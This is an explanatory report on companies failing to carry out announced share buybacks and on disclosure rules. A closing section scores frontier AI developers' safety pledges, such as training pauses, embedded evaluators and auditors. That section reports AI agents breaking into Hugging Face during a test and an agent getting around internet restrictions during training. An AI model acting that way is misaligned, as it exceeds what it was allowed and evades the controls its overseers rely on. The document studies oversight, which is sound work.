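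Investors appear to use a company's own record when it has one, but there is no good evidence that years of other companies failing to carry out their programs made investors more skeptical of a company announcing its first. The most useful missing test would compare investors' responses to first-time announcers in different years, to see whether they were weaker after a period in which other companies had bought back little stock.

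### What lets an audience learn

To learn which companies' announcements to discount, people need to know which programs were carried out, and estimates from company accounts are a poor guide. Using such estimates, Bargeron and colleagues classed 282 programs as unfinished after three years even though the companies had announced that they were complete. These made up roughly one in eight of the completions announced within that time. An investor who relied on the same accounts would have lost trust in some companies that had done what they announced.

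People also tend to hear more about successes. *Construction, Concentration, and (Dis)Continuities in Social Valuations* (Zuckerman, 2011) reviews research on when popular opinion stays close to the facts. Zuckerman explains that it is reasonable to judge a practice by its popularity if its other users have similar needs and their experiences are accurately represented. The second condition often fails because the business press neglects bad experiences. Management fashions still tend to end, since companies adopt a practice, find that it doesn't work for them and drop it. This correction works poorly for unexecuted buybacks because the managers who decided not to buy have no bad experience to report, and the shareholders who might complain first have to notice that the buyback didn't happen.

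Zuckerman also describes an online experiment in which young people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and this made the popular songs more popular. But when the experimenters reversed the ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared to be favorites, new participants, who could hear the songs for themselves, showed clear signs of resisting it. A shareholder who reads that a company will buy back $500 million of stock can't check the claim immediately and may have to wait years to do so.

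Most American buybacks also lack a deadline, so there is no set date on which investors learn that a company hasn't carried one out. A Japanese company has to announce what it bought when a program ends, but an American company that has bought nothing after 18 months can say that its program is still open. The lack of a deadline also makes it hard for a skeptical trader to profit from her doubts. She could bet against a company whose shares rose too much on an announcement, but she has no date by which other investors must recognize the mistake, and ordinary price movements could easily cost her more than the one or two percent she hopes to gain.

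Someone therefore has to do the counting and publish the result. In Wu's study of company conference calls from 2003 to 2020, some analysts did this by asking managers why they had not made the share purchases they had announced. One of his examples is "You haven't repurchased any shares since your announcement a year ago. Why is that?" Analysts who had raised the subject were more likely to downgrade the company if it then failed to buy. Other analysts can listen to the same calls, so a blunt question may also show those with private doubts that others share them.

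## Whether disclosure rules and scrutiny make firms carry programs out

Since 2004, American companies have had to disclose their buybacks in their quarterly reports. Before then, analysts usually had to guess whether a company was carrying out its program. Completion rates seem to have risen around the time the rules changed, but companies also announced fewer programs, so it is unclear whether disclosure made them buy more. There is better evidence that companies buy more when someone asks them about their purchases.

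### What American companies had to reveal from 2004

Before the change, companies reported only the total number of shares they had repurchased in a quarter, according to Ben-Rephael, Oded and Wohl (2013). They did not have to give prices or separate stock market purchases from other transactions. Suppose a company announced a buyback of 10 million shares, bought none in the market, and bought 2 million from a departing founder in a private deal. It could report 2 million repurchased shares, which a shareholder might mistake for progress on the program.

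The new rule took effect in December 2003 and applied to reports for periods ending on or after March 15, 2004. It required companies to report the monthly figures and remaining balance that researchers now use to calculate completion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained that some companies announced programs and then bought few shares or none, and that investors should be able to see how far a company had followed through.

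Simkovic (2009), in *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure on Open-Market Stock Repurchases*, the published version of his 2007 paper, describes a possible abuse other than false signals. If companies announce some buybacks that they don't intend to carry out, investors can't tell which announcements to believe, so they discount them all. Share prices then rise less after an announcement, and a company that does intend to buy can pay less for its shares. This benefits shareholders who don't sell, including managers who hold shares or options, at the expense of those who do.

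*Informed Trading and False Signaling with Open Market Repurchases* (Fried, 2005) argued that the 2004 rule still left managers room for such abuses, because companies report their purchases only afterward. Under the rule, shares that a company buys in early January may not appear in a report until late April or May. Companies also do not have to state a program's size or expiry date when they announce it. Fried wanted companies to disclose their trades in advance.

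### Comparing completion before and after the rule

Simkovic compared his 365 programs from 2004 with Stephens and Weisbach's estimates for programs announced between 1981 and 1990. The table shows his figures for about 20 months after the announcement, with each program's completion capped at 100 percent in the average.

| Measure | 1981–1990 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Average completed | 62.6% | 80.5% |
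| Programs more than 1% complete | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| Programs more than 20% complete | 76.9% | 90.4% |
| Programs more than half complete | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Programs fully complete | 41.3% | 59.9% |

The method of measuring purchases changed along with the rule, which makes the comparison difficult. The older figures are estimated from monthly falls in shares outstanding, so they miss purchases when a company also issues new shares. Simkovic accepts that this understates completion but doubts that it explains a gap of 18 percentage points. He points to Bhattacharya and Dittmar's study of programs from 1985 to 1995, which used a measure that tends to overstate purchases but still found less completion than he did. Applying the old method to the 2004 programs would test more directly how much of the gap remains.

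His sample may also exaggerate completion after the rule. He began with 510 announcements and dropped 38 that only updated existing programs and 16 that overlapped with a program already in the sample. He dropped another 91 because he could not find the company's reports or they lacked the required figures. Companies that bought nothing may have been especially likely to leave out a table of purchases. If all 91 had bought nothing, average completion would have been about 64 percent, almost the same as in the 1980s. That assumption is extreme, because some of these companies had probably merged or left the stock exchange. But fewer than 5 percent of the programs he kept had completed 1 percent or less of their planned purchases after a year, whereas Choubdaran Varnosfaderani reported that 10 to 14 percent of programs or companies had made no purchases by then.

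Simkovic also concludes that companies bought faster under the new rule, but the older figures are inconsistent. They put average completion at 6.3 percent in the quarter of the announcement. They also show that about 5 percent of programs were already complete and another 10 percent were more than half complete, which alone would put the average at 10 percent or higher. The averages and the percentages seem to be offset by one quarter. Moving the averages forward by a quarter would remove most of the early difference in speed but only about three percentage points of the gap at 20 months.

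Data from later years do not suggest that completion rose to 80 percent and stayed there. In the two large datasets built from filings, average completion after two years was only a little above half, below even Simkovic's figure for the 1980s. A comparison across studies can therefore show a rise or a fall, depending on which later study is used. The lower figures do not mean that disclosure reduced completion.

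### Buying more or announcing less

A company can raise its completion rate by buying more shares or by announcing fewer. Suppose 100 companies each announce a buyback of 1 million shares. Sixty buy the full amount and 40 buy nothing, so average completion is 60 percent. If disclosure then persuades 20 of those 40 to stop announcing programs, the average rises to 75 percent, although no company has bought more shares.

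*Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior* (Bonaimé, 2015) found that after the disclosure rule changed, companies announced significantly fewer and slightly smaller programs, and completed significantly more of what they announced. Share prices also rose more when companies announced programs, after controlling for company characteristics. Bonaimé interprets these changes as a decline in false signals.

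The clearest change is therefore in what companies announced. About 11 percent of the 1980s programs were no more than 1 percent complete after 20 months. If companies had never announced them, average completion would have been about 70 percent instead of 62.6 percent. Reaching 80 percent this way alone would require removing nearly every program that was less than one-fifth complete. Smaller announcements do not seem to account for the rest of the rise, because programs in Simkovic's sample averaged 7 percent of a company's shares, about the same as in the 1980s. Higher purchases or better measurement must explain part of it, and completion rates alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

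Disclosure also seems to have made some companies buy back fewer shares. *Mandatory disclosures and opportunism* (2025) examined buybacks that managers use to increase earnings per share, which rise when a company divides the same profit among fewer shares. It found that the 2003 amendment helped investors detect and discount these buybacks, and that companies then made fewer of them. This was an improvement for these companies, because the cuts in employment, investment and research that had accompanied such buybacks also became smaller or disappeared.

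### Profits and taxes in the same years

American profits were growing strongly in 2004 and 2005, and several studies have found that companies with more cash buy back more shares. Completion could therefore have risen without any new rule. But higher profits should also have led companies to announce more programs, and Bonaimé found that they announced fewer.

A tax change could explain the fall in announcements. In 2003, Congress cut the top tax rates on dividends and long-term capital gains to 15 percent, which reduced the advantage of buybacks over dividends. Shareholders who sold often still paid less tax than they would have on a dividend, because they owed tax only on their gain. In Simkovic's example, an investor who receives a $100 dividend pays $15, while one who sells a share for $100 after buying it for $50 pays $7.50. Some companies may still have switched to dividends. If those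 with the weakest reasons for a buyback switched first, the remaining programs would have had higher completion rates. But Simkovic notes that taxes seem to play a fairly small part in payout decisions, possibly because pension funds and many other large shareholders pay none.

Another tax law, passed in October 2004, let multinational companies bring home foreign profits at a reduced tax rate for a limited time. The law gave some of them more cash for buybacks while Simkovic was tracking their programs.

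Profits and taxes together could therefore have produced both of Bonaimé's main results, fewer announcements and higher completion. She acknowledges that economy-wide trends may have affected buybacks, because the rule applied to all companies at once. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, discuss how hard it is to establish cause and effect in studies of disclosure rules. Comparing companies that had voluntarily published their purchases before 2004 with those that had not would partly address this problem. The rule changed less for the voluntary publishers, so if disclosure caused the rise in completion, their rates should have risen less.

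It is also unclear how the rule would work. Simkovic compares it to making poker players show their cards after each hand, which still lets them bluff but may make others trust them less next time. Investors do seem to judge a company by its record, but the penalty for a poor one looks small.

### What next-day reporting did in Britain

British companies had to report each buyback purchase, with its price, by the start of the next trading day. Even so, more than half of the announcements that Andriosopoulos and colleagues studied led to no purchases, which suggests that prompt reporting is not enough to make companies carry out buybacks.

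The British rule made purchases easy to see, but a company that bought nothing had nothing to report. An American company's table shows the balance left under its program each quarter, so an unchanging balance is easy to notice. British companies routinely ask shareholders for annual permission to buy back shares, often without firm plans to use it. If the sample includes announcements of such permission, many of the cases where a company bought nothing are weak evidence of decoupling.

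Andriosopoulos and colleagues found that "disclosure", by which they meant the detail in a company's buyback announcement, predicted completion. Companies that stated the number of shares, the amount in pounds or the percentage of their capital that they intended to buy completed more of their buybacks than those that announced only an intention to buy.

In their view, a company that gives these details tells the market more about its plans and so loses some of its chance to buy cheaply. Its willingness to accept that loss suggests it is serious. But a company that already has a firm plan also finds it easier to state the details, so the announcement may reveal a commitment without strengthening it. A statistical test confirmed that the decision to give details was not independent of completion. The researchers then used a two-stage model to try to separate revealing a commitment from strengthening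 it, and the link between details and completion remained. How convincing this is depends on whether the first stage includes a variable that affects the wording of the announcement without affecting purchases.

Companies that started buying soon after the announcement also completed more, as did those that ran repeated programs. Because all these companies faced the same reporting rule, neither these differences nor those in overconfidence and past record can show what the rule achieved.

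### The American rule that a court struck down

In December 2021, the SEC proposed that companies report share repurchases almost as quickly as Britain requires. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the plan, the main requirement was that companies file a new form the day after a repurchase, giving the number of shares and their average price. The form would also show how many shares they bought on the open market and how many under the safe harbor that protects them from manipulation charges. Companies would separately have to explain why they were buying.

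The SEC's final rule, adopted in May 2023, dropped next-day reporting. It would instead have required companies to publish daily figures once a quarter, explain the aims of their buybacks, and indicate whether executives or directors had traded within four business days of an announcement.

The Chamber challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. On October 31, 2023, the court held that the SEC had not adequately answered comments on how to measure the rule's economic effects or properly shown the rule's benefits. It gave the agency 30 days to fix these problems, and struck down the rule on December 19 after the SEC failed to do so. The court had rejected the claim that making companies explain their buybacks violated their freedom of speech, so its decision did not rule out a better-supported version of the rule.

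| Rule | What investors see | When they see it |
|---|---|---|
| United States before 2004 | Total shares repurchased, without prices | Each quarter |
| United States from 2004 | Monthly purchases, average prices and the remaining balance | Each quarter |
| Britain in the years studied | Each day's purchases and prices | By the start of the next trading day |
| SEC proposal of 2021 | Each day's purchases and average price | The next business day |
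| SEC rule of 2023, struck down | Each day's purchases, plus the reasons for the program | Each quarter |

The decision left the 2004 requirements in place, and the SEC does not appear to have replaced them by 2026. The monthly figures they require are enough to calculate how much of a buyback a firm completed. Daily figures would mainly have helped investors check whether managers timed purchases around their own share sales or a bonus target.

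### Owning shares and checking purchases

Westphal and Zajac (2001) found that companies with more institutional ownership carried out less of their buyback plans. One might expect the opposite, since large shareholders have the most to gain from completed buybacks and have the resources to monitor managers.

Their wider theory suggests a reason. Institutional investors were pressing companies to adopt buybacks, so even executives who wanted to keep the cash had reason to announce one where these investors owned more shares. The pressure to announce was stronger than the pressure to buy, because few people checked whether companies bought the shares. The study corrects for which companies adopt plans. This should remove some of the effect, but only if the correction measures the pressure well.

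Well-informed institutional investors may also keep a company's share price closer to the shares' true value, leaving the company fewer chances to buy them back cheaply. *Insider ownership, institutional ownership, and the timing of open market stock repurchases* (De Cesari, Espenlaub and colleagues, 2009) found that American companies tend to buy after their share price has fallen abnormally and before it rises. If a company buys only when its shares are cheap, low completion would then result from accurate prices rather than neglect. Institutions might also persuade boards to announce larger programs, which would lower the completion rate even if purchases stayed the same.

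In Britain, companies with widely spread ownership completed more of their buybacks, so a company can carry out its program without a large shareholder. A large institutional stake also does not mean that anyone is checking whether the company buys back the shares. A pension fund that owns shares in a thousand companies may have no one who reads their repurchase tables, and it can sell its shares if a company disappoints it. The German banks that promoted shareholder value were better placed to check because they often had seats on supervisory boards.

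Measuring monitoring requires a record of someone checking, and Wu used analysts' questions about buybacks on conference calls. When an analyst raised the subject, the chance that the company bought back shares the following month rose by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of about 15 percent. The amount it spent on buybacks was also higher, by 37 percent of average spending.

Wu found no increase in purchases when only the company mentioned buybacks, or when it did so before the analysts. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises because companies that already plan to buy talk more about buybacks. The effect also remained when he compared calls involving the same company and analysts from the same employer, so it is less likely to result from certain companies attracting certain analysts.

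Wu then tried to isolate questions unrelated to a company's own plans. Some analysts often ask about buybacks, whichever company they are covering. For each call, Wu calculated the share of participating analysts who had asked other companies about buybacks in the past year, and used this to predict how much discussion of buybacks there would be. The estimated effect was similar in size but less precise. Analysts who often ask about buybacks may still specialize in the kind of company that makes them, so this test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A company could also respond by making planned purchases earlier, which would raise next month's figure without changing the final total. Wu still concludes that companies under more pressure follow through more.

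This is the best evidence here that scrutiny changes what companies do. It also suggests that the 2004 rule is more useful than the average completion rates can show. Analysts need to know that a company has bought nothing for a year before they can ask why, and they can see this in a quarterly table.

### Scrutiny and recoupling outside finance

Marquis and Qian (2014), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, studied social responsibility reporting by about 1,600 listed companies between 2006 and 2009, after the Chinese government had signaled that it wanted such reports. Companies that depended on the government in certain ways were more likely to issue them. Whether the reports had substance depended more on the risk that officials would check, and reports were generally less symbolic where that risk was higher. Marquis and Qian did not observe inspections but inferred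 the risk from a company's ties to the bureaucracy and the development of its regional government. Companies can also produce a detailed report more easily than they can improve their conduct. Still, the findings suggest that a company can feel pressure to adopt a policy without feeling equal pressure to carry it out, as may have happened with American buybacks.

Recoupling, when practice comes to match a policy, can also begin inside an organization. In *From Ritual to Reality*, Tilcsik (2010) followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had formally adopted rule-based budgeting while officials kept allocating money as before. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the new method. Many of them believed in it, and as they gained influence, they put it into practice.

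This change would be more likely with a policy that needs permanent staff than with a buyback, which does not need a department of specialists whose careers depend on it. A single agency shows that the change is possible, but not how often symbolic policies lead to it.

Recoupling can be hard on the people who have to change their work. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett 2010) describes two years of observation at an American elementary school where teachers had long controlled their own classrooms despite official demands for accountability. A new principal enforced those demands and supervised teaching closely. Teachers lost familiar routines and much of their independence, and described the result as "turmoil". The gap between policy and practice had let them work in ways they understood, much as Meyer and Rowan had argued, and closing it did not in itself improve the teaching.

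Carrying out an announced program can also hurt shareholders. Managers who buy back overpriced shares to satisfy an impatient analyst raise their completion rate but leave the remaining shareholders worse off.

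## What frontier AI developers pledged on safety and what they did

American companies have to report how many shares they buy back, but AI developers file no comparable reports on their safety pledges. A safety pledge is a public statement by an AI developer that it will do, fund, publish or refrain from something for safety. Outsiders have to combine the company's posts with reports from journalists, former employees and evaluators to find out whether it carried out a pledge. On that evidence, OpenAI carried out two costly training pauses in 2026, and Anthropic withdrew an older pledge to pause. Both companies have only partly kept their September 2026 promises to bring in outside evaluators.

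### A fixed rule for the verdicts

A fair verdict starts with the developer's exact words, their date, and any deadline or condition. The next step is to look for evidence of action, both from the developer and from someone independent of it. Each pledge then gets one of six verdicts, judged as of early December 2026:

- **kept**, if the developer did what it promised, on time where it had set a date;
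- **partly kept**, if it did some of what it promised, or did it on narrower terms;
- **late**, if the date passed before it acted, whether or not it acted afterward;
- **withdrawn**, if it publicly dropped the pledge;
- **not yet due**, if the deadline or condition still lies ahead;
- **impossible to verify from outside**, if only the developer has the figures or records that would settle the matter.

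A conditional pledge binds only if a stated event occurs. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. Until it has such a model, the developer does nothing whether or not it is sincere, so its inaction isn't evidence either way. If such pledges counted as kept, a company with ten untested promises could claim a perfect record.

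The developer usually runs the tests that decide whether the condition has been met, so outsiders find this as hard to check as a manager's claim that the company's shares were never cheap enough to buy back. The developer can also rewrite the condition before it is met.

Openly withdrawing a pledge is different from keeping it on paper and ignoring it. Suppose two developers each promise to spend 10 percent of their research budget on safety but spend only 3 percent. The first announces that it is dropping the target, so employees, customers and legislators can respond. The second leaves the promise on its website and keeps getting credit for it. Only the second is still decoupling policy from practice, but the first hasn't kept its pledge either, and some people may have joined the company or decided not to regulate it because of that pledge.

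| Pledge | Made | Deadline or condition | Stated quantity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: computing power for alignment research | July 2023 | Four years | 20% of the computing power secured by then | Impossible to verify from outside |
| Google and others: reports on significant new models | July 2023 | Public release of a model | One report per model | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic lacks | None | Withdrawn |
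| Seoul signatories: safety frameworks | May 2024 | February 2025 | One framework per company | Partly kept as a group, late at xAI |
| OpenAI: pause in training models for deployment | August 2026 | None | Two weeks | Kept |
| OpenAI: wider pause for its most capable models | September 2026 | Until it is confident in new safeguards | None | Kept, but outsiders can't check the condition for resuming |
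| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | September 2026 | None | None | Partly kept |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | September 2026 | None | None | Partly kept |
| Anthropic: investment in evaluation | September 2026 | Five years | At least $1 billion | Not yet due |
| Six companies: external auditors | September 2026 | December 31, 2026 | One auditor per company | Not yet due |
| Six companies: board committees | September 2026 | January 31, 2027 | One meeting per company | Not yet due |

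### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the effort. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its total computing budget never came close to the promised 20 percent.

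This pledge states a quantity, so in principle its completion rate can be calculated. "Secured to date" fixes the total at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later growth should not raise the target. But the timetable was unclear. Quartz cites a person who said that OpenAI never established whether the team would get 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. If this means 1 to 2 percent of the July 2023 total, the team received 5 to 10 percent of the full four-year amount. If the pledge is instead spread evenly at 5 percent a year, only a little over 4 percent was due by the time the team closed, and it received roughly a quarter to a half of that. Neither estimate is reliable, because the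 1 to 2 percent figure is second-hand and may refer to a share of OpenAI's larger total in later years.

In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it continued to uphold the commitment, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the 20 percent as covering safety work across the whole company. The announcement suggests a narrower reading, because OpenAI presented the computing power and the new team together. A company-wide total could also include product safety work that OpenAI would have done anyway.

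The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI has not published how much computing power it has allocated, so the company-wide claim can't be verified. The sources' accounts are still good evidence that the team itself received far less than most people expected. A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain this. OpenAI had promised a share of computing power it said it already had, so its leaders had to choose which teams would get it.

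### Safety frameworks and model reports

A promise to publish a document is much easier for outsiders to check. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework describes the level at which the company would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level.

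METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks in March 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models. The company promised a revised version within three months, missed that date and published it in August.

The count is weak evidence of how good the frameworks are. Most of their commitments are conditional, such as a promise to add safeguards if a model becomes capable of serious cyberattacks. A company can therefore keep its Seoul pledge by publishing new pledges that are not yet due.

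Google was late to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* of July 2023, Google and six other companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card, a short report of this kind, until April 16.

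Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. This defense has some merit, because the 2023 text set no specific deadline. But the public was already using the model, and a safety report is most useful to them before or at release. If a company can avoid publishing a report by calling a release experimental, the promise covers much less than it seems to.

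### Anthropic's withdrawn pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if a model approached a new level and the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic never announced that both conditions for a pause had been met. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the next level of safeguards, so it could continue without pausing. Shortly before the release, however, it had narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The policy apparently led Anthropic to add protections, but Anthropic also controlled how demanding they were.

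Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. That month, Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones continued.

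The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. A pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close behind, which is also when outsiders would most want a binding promise. But Anthropic changed the policy in public, so people no longer have reason to rely on the old version. The pledge should be classed as withdrawn. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused if the conditions for a pause had been met before the change.

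### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work in the summer of 2026. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was also preparing a model called Astra that it thought might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its safety framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from rewards for good results. The company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while looking for more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

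OpenAI reported that these steps brought great costs and delays, and many jobs remained paused until the company could move them to more secure systems. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI later said it started the large run on August 28, ten days after the announcement. The delay was real, but outsiders can't tell whether the evidence OpenAI had gathered by then was strong enough.

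The September pause was wider. After an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run on September 20, OpenAI said it would stop other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety test results. Shelving the release makes it less likely that the pause was only for show.

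Still, OpenAI announced both pauses when it had already begun them or was about to, which left little time for practice to fall short of the promise. In this respect the announcements were more like reporting share purchases than authorizing them. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since its agents had attacked another company and might do so again. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay after an accident, but weaker evidence that it would keep a promise made years earlier to stop for as long as necessary while a competitor caught up.

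### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay committing the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company and check its safety practices. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, describes access comparable to an employee's. With that access, evaluators could watch models in training, speak to staff and check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments.

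The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

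Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. "Expect" is weaker than "will", much as a buyback authorization is weaker than an order to buy. An even pace would be $200 million a year each, so by September 2027 one could calculate an early completion rate if the companies published their spending and explained what counted. If Anthropic pays Accenture $50 million to evaluate its models and Accenture spends it on evaluators, both companies might count the same $50 million.

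Negotiations over publication soon put the first part of the pledge in doubt. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as of October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports.

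By October 15, METR had much of what Amodei had promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported the details Anthropic provided. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto findings, and METR could publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

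Other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needed approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic has therefore partly kept the pledge. METR's terms come close to the original wording, but the terms for others are weaker. Most of the evidence for these terms comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic published a critical METR report without major cuts, that would be better evidence that the arrangement works as described.

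### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Altman answered Amodei on September 12 by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms were narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

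| Evaluator | Main task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks across the company | No access to customer data, privileged information or model design |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behavior in one training run | A second, broader assessment still needs an agreement on scope |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Look for models working against their developers | Staff contacts need approval; four months |
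| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI; six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models in training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, so some caution is warranted, but the assessors' own announcements confirm many of the limits. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read the internal Slack messages in which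 OpenAI employees discuss their work.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and pledges. He also quoted Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni had watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. The three researchers may hold a grudge over being fired, but they gave similar accounts and had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack.

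OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

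These concessions are valuable, and four qualified teams now have access to models and records that outsiders rarely see. But access limited to approved contacts and a fixed list of questions falls short of employee-level access, so OpenAI has only partly kept its pledge. The follow-on work planned with Transluce for early 2027, with access to more models, will give some sign of whether OpenAI intends to keep it fully.

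Even full access might not achieve its purpose. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings tested. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had worse judgment than human researchers. A developer could therefore keep its promise on evaluators in full and still miss dangerous behavior, which would be means–ends decoupling.

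### Auditors and board committees under the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) made related promises at the White House on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes their voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In the accord, which NPR quotes, they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

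The accord's deadlines came later. On December 3, administration officials met the companies to discuss carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would put internal controls in place, all by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

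As of early December, none of these promises is overdue. The new dates are still an improvement, because a pledge to hire an auditor with no deadline can never be overdue. The wording on board committees is weaker than the rest, because a company whose committee first meets in March can say that it aimed for January.

Judging whether a developer has kept its promise of an auditor should also take more than the auditor's name. It should include what the auditor may examine, for how long, and whether it depends on the developer for other business. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. But the accord's auditor is supposed to monitor model safety, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and covers one set of tests.

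### What the scorings measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to score many companies at once. It scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by 2024, using only information each company had published. It broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company reports inappropriate uses of its models.

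The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent, close to the overall average. This suggests that some companies described their security and the rest published nothing usable.

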